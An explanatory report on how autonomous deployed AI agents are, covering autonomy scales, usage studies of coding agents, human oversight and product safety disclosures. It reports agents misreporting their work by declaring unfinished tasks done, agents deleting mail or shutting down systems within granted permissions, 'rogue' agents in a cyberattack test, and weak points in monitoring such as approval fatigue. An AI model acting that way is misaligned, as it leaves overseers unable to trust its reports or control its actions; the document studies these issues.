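# How autonomous deployed AI agents are, and whether the risk begins before AGI

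## What does it mean for an AI agent to be autonomous?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that continues the text it receives) that uses software tools in a loop, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. Agents write and run code, manage files, send email, operate accounts and post on sites such as Moltbook, a social network built for them. Companies advertise agents' autonomy, and many researchers and officials worry about it. They disagree about whether the danger comes from how capable agents are, whether they amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a disputed label for AI that matches people across most intellectual work), or what permissions and supervision people give them. They also use the word "autonomous" to mean quite different things.

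They do not agree on "agent" either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion to the term's arrival in computer science in the 1970s and find that leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises working without the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasises that the model directs its own processes and use of tools rather than following a fixed script. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter before he settled on one in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Readers can check each part of that definition against a real system.

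### From a language model to an agent

A language model stores nothing between requests. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that even in an ordinary chat, the surrounding software, called the harness, resends the whole conversation to the model every time the user types a new line. To turn the model into an agent, the harness opens each session with hidden instructions (the system prompt) that describe the available tools and the exact format for requesting one. If the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model outputs the name of a weather function and the city. The harness recognises the pattern, runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer text back to the model. This cycle, known as a tool call, repeats until the task is finished or something requires a person.

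Willison estimates that a basic agent takes a few dozen lines of code. What an agent can do depends largely on its tools. Most coding agents have a dozen or more, and the most powerful tools execute arbitrary commands, which lets the agent do nearly everything the computer can do. The running conversation serves as short-term memory, and Willison considers extra tools the most promising way to provide longer-term memory.

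Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an AI agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. In its example, an agent handles an expenses claim by reading photographs of receipts, extracting the amounts, and submitting them through the company's system. Without the submission tool, it could read a receipt but not file it. Users of Anthropic's products can also set permissions for each kind of action to always allow, needs approval, or block, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation.

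Someone also has to start the loop. The owner is the person or firm that sets up and runs the agent, and the user is whoever makes the request. The two are often the same person, but the user can also be another agent, which is why Willison left "set by a user" out of his definition. Once the loop is running, the person can leave. In *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the news agency Anadolu that this is the defining feature of agents, and that the work continues while you have a shower or go to sleep.

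### Capability, agency and autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as "the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without ...". They distinguish it from capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, as measured by tests, and from agency, which is the capacity to formulate an intention for an action and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts the action, and acknowledge that some people deny that software has true intentions. An agent's tools widen or narrow its agency.

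Their example of two agents shows how agency and autonomy can differ. One has only a calculator and runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but stops to ask for the user's feedback before going further, so it has more agency and less autonomy. A single action by the second agent could do far more damage, but a person has a chance to object first.

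Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, draw a similar distinction from inside ExxonMobil. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature before doing it. They rate what an agent can do on one scale and what the firm permits it to do on another, with the first setting only an upper limit on the second. They describe a data engineering agent that they rated as highly capable but deliberately held to a lower level of permission.

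Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, object that nobody can choose agency and autonomy independently in practice. The less a person is involved, the fewer errors a person will catch, so an unattended agent is reliable only if its actions stay within what the model can handle alone. They grade agency by what an action touches: supplied text only, safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to reverse, and changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They consider an agent workable if it scans new legislation all day but cannot alter any official record, or if it can alter records but acts only on a human's command. An agent that files contracts without anyone approving the steps faces the highest barriers to deployment. Their argument concerns which combinations are prudent. An owner can still build the imprudent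 ones, so agency and autonomy remain distinct.

Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy has a harder problem. They would first run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent passes some threshold of success, and assign its level by how much help it needed. But an agent can fail the unassisted round either because its settings make it wait for a person or because its model is too weak. A stronger model could therefore raise the agent's level with no change in its design, even though the definition was meant to keep capability and autonomy separate.

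### Five levels and one inbox

The scale defines each level by the user's role. The controls and examples below come from Feng and colleagues, who classified the systems from public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Control that the design must include | Example systems |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user manages the planning, and invokes or approves actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
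| L2, collaborator | Control can pass either way, and both sides share a view of progress | OpenAI's Operator (which, despite its name, is not at L1) |
| L3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4, approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist (both research systems) |

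Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with a single research request, and an email backlog works as well. Suppose an agent's owner has 600 unread messages, and the agent can read, search, label, draft, send and delete mail. The model and tools are the same at every level, and only the design of the interaction changes.

At L1, the owner works through the inbox herself. She asks the agent to summarize a long thread or to draft a reply, which she reads and sends. The agent can do little without her knowledge, but its summary can leave out an important sentence, and she will not find out unless she reads the original.

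At L2, she and the agent divide the work. She answers clients while the agent sorts newsletters and receipts, and she can edit its labels or take over at any moment. But she is now focused on her own tasks. If the agent files an unpaid invoice under "receipts", she could see the mistake by opening that folder, but she has no reason to open it.

At L3, the agent leads. It proposes a plan and asks her which senders matter and how formal the replies should be. She can ask for changes, but she may not be able to take over the work directly. The errors to worry about come from questions the agent never asks her. For example, if it wrongly assumes what counts as an old conversation, it can repeat that mistake across several hundred messages.

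At L4, she only approves the agent's actions. The agent clears the backlog and stops only when it lacks a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that she or the designers marked as consequential, such as sending mail outside the company. Either someone has to specify these actions in advance or the agent has to recognise them as they come up, and Feng and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. They also worry that users will rubber-stamp requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem as approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

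At L5 the user has an activity log and an off-switch, but no way to redirect the work. She won't see a problem until she reads the log, and she can stop the agent only if the switch is within reach. Northeastern University's *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave* describes an owner who could not stop her agent from her phone and had to sprint to the computer it was running on. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of L5 outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments and for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

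A "human in the loop" usually means a person who must approve an action, or can correct it, before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three separate traditions: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person gives authorisation; and machine learning, where the person's feedback trains the system. Users of agents now have all three roles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes approval in the loop from monitoring "on the loop", which is roughly the step from L4 to L5. The levels are based on which of these positions a person occupies, regardless of whether she is paying attention, so an L4 agent whose owner approves everything is in practice close to L5.

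A level number also means little without the name of its scale. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) placed agents that sent email, managed files and ran commands at only the third level of Mirsky's (2025) six-level scale, because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. The next level requires an agent to notice that limit and hand over to a human. An agent that never realises it should ask for help therefore ranks low on Mirsky's scale, but it may rank high on a scale based on the user's role, because it does not consult the user.

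### What a single scale leaves out

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change the environment. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal the agent pursues directly, to goals it must break into many subgoals and balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle, and is the dimension most closely related to debates about AGI.

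They score an agent's efficacy on a grid of causal impact and environment. Causal impact can be observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world through people who act on its output) or physical. Constrained impact in a physical environment scores 3, the same as intermediate impact in a mediated one. They then profile four systems.

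| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can affect only the outcome of a game of Go and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat them alike. The profile also covers the model's tools and environment, so the same model scores differently when either changes. If the owner of the inbox connects her agent to her bank, the agent's efficacy rises even though her involvement stays the same.

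The framework now fits somewhat awkwardly with the agents that matter most here. An agent that deletes files on a live server has no obvious place in the grid, because it is not in a simulation, does not wait for a human intermediary and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some ability to act more directly through software, and they say the grid needs refinement. They also treat autonomy as a capacity of the system, which is closer to capability than the view of Feng and colleagues, who treat it as a design setting.

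### Acting alone and choosing ends

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put independence from oversight on one axis and the generation of new goals at the far end of another. In philosophy, "autonomy" covers both. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) traces the word to the Greek for giving oneself the law. It distinguishes the philosophical sense, the ability to decide one's own goals, from the usual sense in AI, the absence of real-time human intervention. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls these strong and weak autonomy, and describes a weakly autonomous system as one that chooses its actions under goals someone else defined. The L5 agent with the inbox is autonomous in the weak sense, because it works unwatched on a task its owner gave it.

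News reports often shift from the weak sense of autonomy to the strong one. The Journal's *What is an AI 'agent', how can it 'go rogue'* says that humans set the goals, but also describes "rogue AI agents" that escaped. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* quotes a New York Times description of "A.I. bots going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack" during a test by OpenAI. The commentary, by a scholar of technology law and ethics, replies that software with a fixed objective and no specified limits will pursue every available option, and that talk of rogue agents makes the companies look helpless. Thickstun told Anadolu that such incidents do not amount to the science-fiction scenario of AI beyond human control, but the security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed, citing the growing number of incidents.

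Even people who know better can easily slip from seeing an AI as autonomous to seeing it as sentient. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who configured their own AI companions, one owner had scheduled the times when her agent would wake, and during one of them it searched a school's website. She knew she had set the schedule but credited the agent with choosing the activity. Another owner said she knew AI had no consciousness but that hers felt like a being with a soul. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) collects earlier findings that people who perceive more autonomy in a thing also tend to perceive more sentience in it.

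The companion's owner was partly right, though, because nobody told the agent to search that website. When a person gives an agent a broad goal, the model generates the intermediate steps, sometimes including ones that no person would have chosen. Willison states flatly that AI agents cannot form their own goals and intentions. That is plausible for final goals but less so for subgoals, where most of the trouble arises. A report in Scientific American said that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage".

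*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over the pursuit of its goals, regardless of who wrote them. An agent whose owner wrote every instruction can still be autonomous if the owner no longer has any operative authority over it. For questions of risk, this test is more useful than asking where the goals came from, because an investigator can check who was able to intervene but not what the agent "wanted".

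### Granted autonomy, exercised autonomy and unauthorised action

Granted autonomy is what the owner and the product's settings allow an agent to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what the agent does without a person's involvement. If an inbox owner lets her agent send replies freely but it still checks a third of them with her, it exercises less autonomy than she granted.

An unauthorised action is one outside what the agent was permitted or asked to do. For example, an agent whose settings require approval for every email might send the text in a calendar invitation, which needs no approval. Or an agent might delete emails because its owner typed "do not delete anything" but left the delete tool switched on. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, argues that regulators should stop writing rules for an agent's supposed judgement and look instead at access permissions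 and software boundaries, which actually govern what it does to the outside world. That advice fits the calendar case, where a boundary had a gap. In the deletion case there was no boundary, so the safety of the emails depended on how the model responded to the owner's instruction.

An agent can cause harm without taking any unauthorised action. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher at IIIT-Hyderabad, gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce a company's computing infrastructure costs and finds that shutting down certain systems is an efficient solution. If its permissions allow the shutdown and nobody told it which systems to keep running, the damage falls within the autonomy it was granted, and a search for agents that exceeded their limits would miss it.

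## How much do agents in everyday use do without a person?

Coding agents usually work for less than a minute before they finish, ask a question or are interrupted by the user. About one run in a thousand lasts most of an hour. These figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most detailed public study of what users let agents do and what the agents then do. Anthropic studied its own products and used its own model to label much of the data, so its results are most credible where outsiders have found something similar.

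### What Anthropic could observe

One of Anthropic's two sources was Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code requests into whole sessions, so it can time each run, check whether the user approved every action, and count interruptions. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, and their habits there may not carry over to other work.

The other source was the public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from it, covering far more kinds of work. Anthropic cannot reliably link those calls into sessions, so it had Claude judge each one separately, based on the instructions and conversation that came before it. If an agent looks up a customer, drafts a refund and then pays it, the sample may contain only one of those steps.

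Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long jobs. A coding agent that edits files 200 times has 200 chances to appear in the sample, while an agent that books a restaurant table has one or two. The API percentages therefore describe the volume of agents' activity, not the proportion of agents or customers that work in a particular way.

### How long a coding agent runs

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

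The longest turns changed much more. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, the length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the doubling of users between January and mid-February changed the mix of turns, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

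Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. If a new model does in ten minutes what an older one did in twenty, the turn is half as long even though the user has delegated just as much. More ambitious requests make turns longer. The user may also be reading along during a long turn, ready to stop the agent.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. It contains almost 18,000 coding sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the comparison below covers only those.

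| Claude Code measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| Turns in which the agent asks for clarification | More than the user interrupts | About 3% |

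The developers in the independent sample are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code repository, so the exact values may not generalise. Still, a different group of researchers studying a different population found the same pattern of very short typical turns and a few very long ones.

A person may still supervise an agent that writes all the code. Baumann and colleagues found that in 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer finally saved, a practice known as vibe coding. The share of sessions that were vibe-coded grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. These users objected to the agent's work about as often as other users did. Across all sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on half of their prompts. They still missed some problems. An automatic scanner found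 that vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credit each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average and occasionally more than a hundred. When Claude also did most of the planning, the average rose to about 16.

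A typical Claude Code user decides what she wants and leaves the method to the agent. She delegates a lot even when a turn lasts 45 seconds, because the agent can run many commands in that time.

### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Under full auto-approve, the agent takes every step without asking permission. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

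More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They can trust the agent more and still interrupt it more because interrupting substitutes for approving each action beforehand. Suppose the agent wants to run ten commands and the fourth is a mistake. A new user is asked to approve the fourth command and refuses, which doesn't count as an interruption. An experienced user has already allowed all ten, so she has to interrupt the agent while it is running.

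Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters. The evidence is consistent with this, but also with other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. And because the comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. The most experienced group are therefore very heavy users, who may have been unusual from the start.

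With a 9% interruption rate, most of the other 91% of turns presumably needed no intervention. The study cannot show how many of them contained a mistake that an attentive person would have stopped, so it cannot establish whether monitoring works as well as approval. Approval is itself a doubtful standard, given the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

### When the agent stops itself

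The agent can also hand control back. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get a password or other access in 12%. Only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Most of the others were to get something the agent needed to continue the task, which is useful but gives less protection against a harmful action.

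Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and considers this a safety property. It cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments and that a planning feature in the product may affect the figures.

Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions than Anthropic did. In their sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. They call the gap surprising. Part of it may come from how they define a clarification. Their example is a call to a special question-asking tool, and a question typed as ordinary text at the end of a turn might not be counted. Their users also differ from Anthropic's. Until somebody applies one definition to both sets of sessions, the claim that the agent stops itself more often than people stop it remains unconfirmed.

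Users often have to point out the agent's errors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of the SWE-chat collection. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Only 9% of these episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and 91% of those resolutions took an explicit correction from the developer. These figures probably exaggerate how much the agents depended on people, because an episode was counted only if the developer complained, which excludes mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed first.

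The agent misreported its own work in nearly 23% of the episodes, for example by declaring an unfinished task done. A user watching every step can spot this, but after an hour away may have little except the agent's report to go on. Tang and colleagues found that over 90% of all the episodes led to extra work and lost trust but no irreversible damage. That figure is approximate, because their automatic judge agreed with human experts on severity only 64% of the time.

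Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product, because all three affect when an agent stops. The product's default setting determines whether the agent must initially ask before acting. The user can switch that requirement off, and the model may still ask. The same model can therefore run for ten seconds for one user and forty minutes for another. A test before release cannot predict which, because the user's habits and final settings don't exist yet. But the description understates the developer's role. In Claude Code, Anthropic chose the default and trained the model to ask questions, so it controls two of the three influences.

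### A million tool calls

The API sample is broader, and its results are more reassuring. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that the labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but that some labels of human involvement were wrong. A conversation can contain text from a person who is not directing the agent, as when an agent moderates other people's messages. So at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000 in the sample, had no apparent human involvement. However, that 27% could include work that a customer reviewed later in a system Anthropic cannot see.

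People were less involved in harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Anthropic adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

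Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, but hiding code that steals access keys inside apparently normal software scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic thinks many of these high-risk groups were security tests, but it cannot separate tests from real use, or tell whether an agent that traded cryptocurrency was moving real money.

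This matters more for the rare cases than for the averages. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and a single one could be serious. Anthropic also left out any group of actions that came from too few customers, to protect their privacy, so a dangerous use by one or two firms would not appear in the results. The sample therefore supports the claim that most agent activity is low in risk, but provides little evidence about the most dangerous activity.

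Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code, compare versions and undo changes. In law or medicine, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects trust may develop more slowly there.

Evidence from outside software is more limited. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who used an agent that Perplexity, an AI search company, built into a web browser. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as showing that early users gave the agent a wide range of tasks, including shopping, travel, learning and job-hunting. Anthropic describes productivity and learning as the dominant uses. These findings cover what people delegate, not how closely they watch. *How are AI agents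 used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, notes that there is also little evidence on which environments agents can reach and whether anything constrains them there.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic argues that its results point to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people could make agents much more autonomous just by loosening their settings, without any advance in the technology.

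The capability measure usually cited here is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that estimates the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

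Anthropic reports METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which it gives as nearly five hours, alongside a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that this doesn't mean even the boldest users hold the agent to a seventh of what it could do, because five hours is how long a *person* would need. An agent that takes 40 minutes over a job that would take a programmer five hours is working at the full length of its horizon. On a service that runs the same model two and a half times as fast, as one of Anthropic's does, the same turn would last 16 minutes and the job would be no smaller. The gap between the two figures is therefore not evidence of an overhang.

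Anthropic has two better arguments for an overhang. First, the longest turns grew steadily across model releases, whereas one would expect sudden jumps if capability were the only limit. Second, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff figures are weak evidence because Anthropic also released better models in those months, which would produce both changes. The steady growth is more persuasive, although users who switch to a new model gradually would also smooth out a jump.

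Anthropic's follow-up study offers some further evidence that certain users get more independent work out of similar models. A prompt from an expert in the task typically led to about 12 actions, and one from a novice led to about five. Much of that difference came from the kind of work and other circumstances. After adjusting for these and for model family, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was still associated with about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more from bottom to top.

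Whether this amounts to an overhang depends on what it means for a model to "handle" a task. At the 50% horizon, the agent fails half the time, in a test where failure has no consequences. A company running an agent on its live systems would want a much higher success rate, so it could safely delegate only much shorter tasks. Part of what Anthropic calls an overhang may be sensible caution.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an automatic classifier sorted the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would have needed. Among successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, over half involved at least one human intervention. These researchers use agents all day at the company that makes the models, so if anyone could leave an agent alone with a day's work, they should be able to. Still, nearly half of the successes involved no intervention,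 and the classifier did not establish that the other tasks would have failed without one. A researcher may step in because she has changed her mind. OpenAI takes the results to mean that agents still need significant human steering, and more of it as tasks get harder.

### Why companies keep agents on a short lead

Businesses that build agents for their staff or customers have been more cautious than individual programmers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build such agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They concentrated on 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

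The developers had mostly chosen these limits. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval for clinicians. It always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, and has freedom only within each step. Another team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems but can only write a report, which an engineer then reads. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with strict checks on its output.

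The main reason was reliability. Teams found it hard to predict what an agent would do over many steps, and often had no quick way to test whether the result was right. For example, a mistake by an AI agent used in insurance may come to light only when a claim fails. Pan and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately give up some of the agent's capability to keep control. This fits Anthropic's claim that agents could do more than their owners allow, but the reliability problems are a good reason for owners to limit them.

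The survey relies on what developers said about their own systems, and the researchers found many of these developers through their professional networks and events at Berkeley. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, before the models that now lead METR's measurements came out. Pan and colleagues say that readers should treat the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.

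### Several agents at once, and nobody watching

More recent figures suggest that people are giving agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The model based its estimates on the text of the requests, so the figures show how much users asked for but not whether the agent finished the job. The sample was also small, at 0.1% of individual users, and included only those who let OpenAI train on their data.

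Agents are still far from universal. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts. About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

Inside OpenAI, nearly 29% of users ran five or more agents at once at some point in that week. The median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on the day measured, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only because they run several agents in parallel. Someone with 71 hours of agent work who watched for all 16 waking hours could give each hour of that work less than 14 minutes of attention. The person responsible therefore sees only a fraction of what the agents do, even if each turn is short and each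 agent stops when it should, so turn length does not capture this gap in oversight.

All of these session studies also leave out runs that involve no person from the start. Anthropic timed only interactive Claude Code sessions in both its original study and its follow-up, and it says in the follow-up that the non-interactive use it excluded is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues dropped turns run by automatic scripts, and Baumann and colleagues filtered out sessions that appeared to come from bots. An agent that a program starts every night is therefore missing from every measurement of running time above, although it has less supervision than any of the agents the researchers timed. Such agents can appear in Anthropic's API sample, among the 27% or more of tool calls with no apparent human involvement, but Anthropic cannot tell from that sample how long they ran.

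## Who decides how much an agent may do?

Up to four parties set the limits on a single agent. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and to ask about others. The company that builds the product chooses the tools and decides which actions need approval. A business that buys the product may configure it for its own work, and the person who uses it approves actions when asked or turns off the approval requests. All four are separate in Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot makes the product, a customer sets up the agent and the customer's staff work with it. With Claude Code, Anthropic is both the developer and the product maker. Someone who runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, sets many of these limits alone by editing its configuration files.

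When several parties share control of an agent, each lacks information that another has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) points out that a company like HubSpot cannot foresee every use of its agents, while its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Each party may assume that another has taken care of safety.

### What thirty products allow

The Index covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates found through searches with language models. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least L2 on the five-level scale, make three or more tool calls on its own from a general request, be able to change things on a computer, and handle varied tasks. It also needed either a large audience or a prominent developer, and the public had to be able to use it without programming skills. These rules excluded agents that only write code,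 such as GitHub Copilot, but Claude Code qualified because people can use it for other work. Since the rules select for autonomy, the Index cannot show how much autonomy agents have in general.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, and a second annotator checked every entry. They used only public information, such as documentation, demonstrations and papers, and did not test the agents themselves. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The autonomy levels therefore reflect how companies present their products.

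| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy levels | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 once running | 69 of 104 (66%) |

A chat assistant typically carries out one set of actions and waits for the next message, although the same product may have a research mode that runs at L3 or higher. A browser agent navigates websites by clicking and typing. With two of the five browser agents, the user cannot easily intervene between the request and the result.

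Enterprise agents have two ranges of autonomy because people are closely involved in building them but often absent when they run. An employee uses a visual editor to choose what will start the agent, what it may do and which checks apply. After that, a new email or a change in a database can start it with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues name six products that work this way, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise. If the employee who built the agent forgot an exception, the mistake recurs in every run until someone notices it. A demonstration of the editor gives buyers a poor idea of how the agent will work later, because it shows a person making every decision.

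Approval requirements vary as well. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four products ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 document a way to pause or stop the agent. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n document none, even though their agents run autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, an administrator can stop a misbehaving agent only by stopping every agent or withdrawing the deployment.

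Companies publish little about the safety of their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 products they found no internal safety results, and for 23 no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Companies may have done tests and kept them private, but customers still have to decide how much freedom to give an agent without seeing those tests.

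### Three products compared

Staufer and colleagues describe three products in detail. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates between L2 and L4. It works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as checking out of an online shop. OpenAI has published a safety report specific to this agent.

Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, operates at L4 to L5. After the user makes a request, it proceeds without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no documented sandbox, although Perplexity has published research on defending against hidden instructions in web pages.

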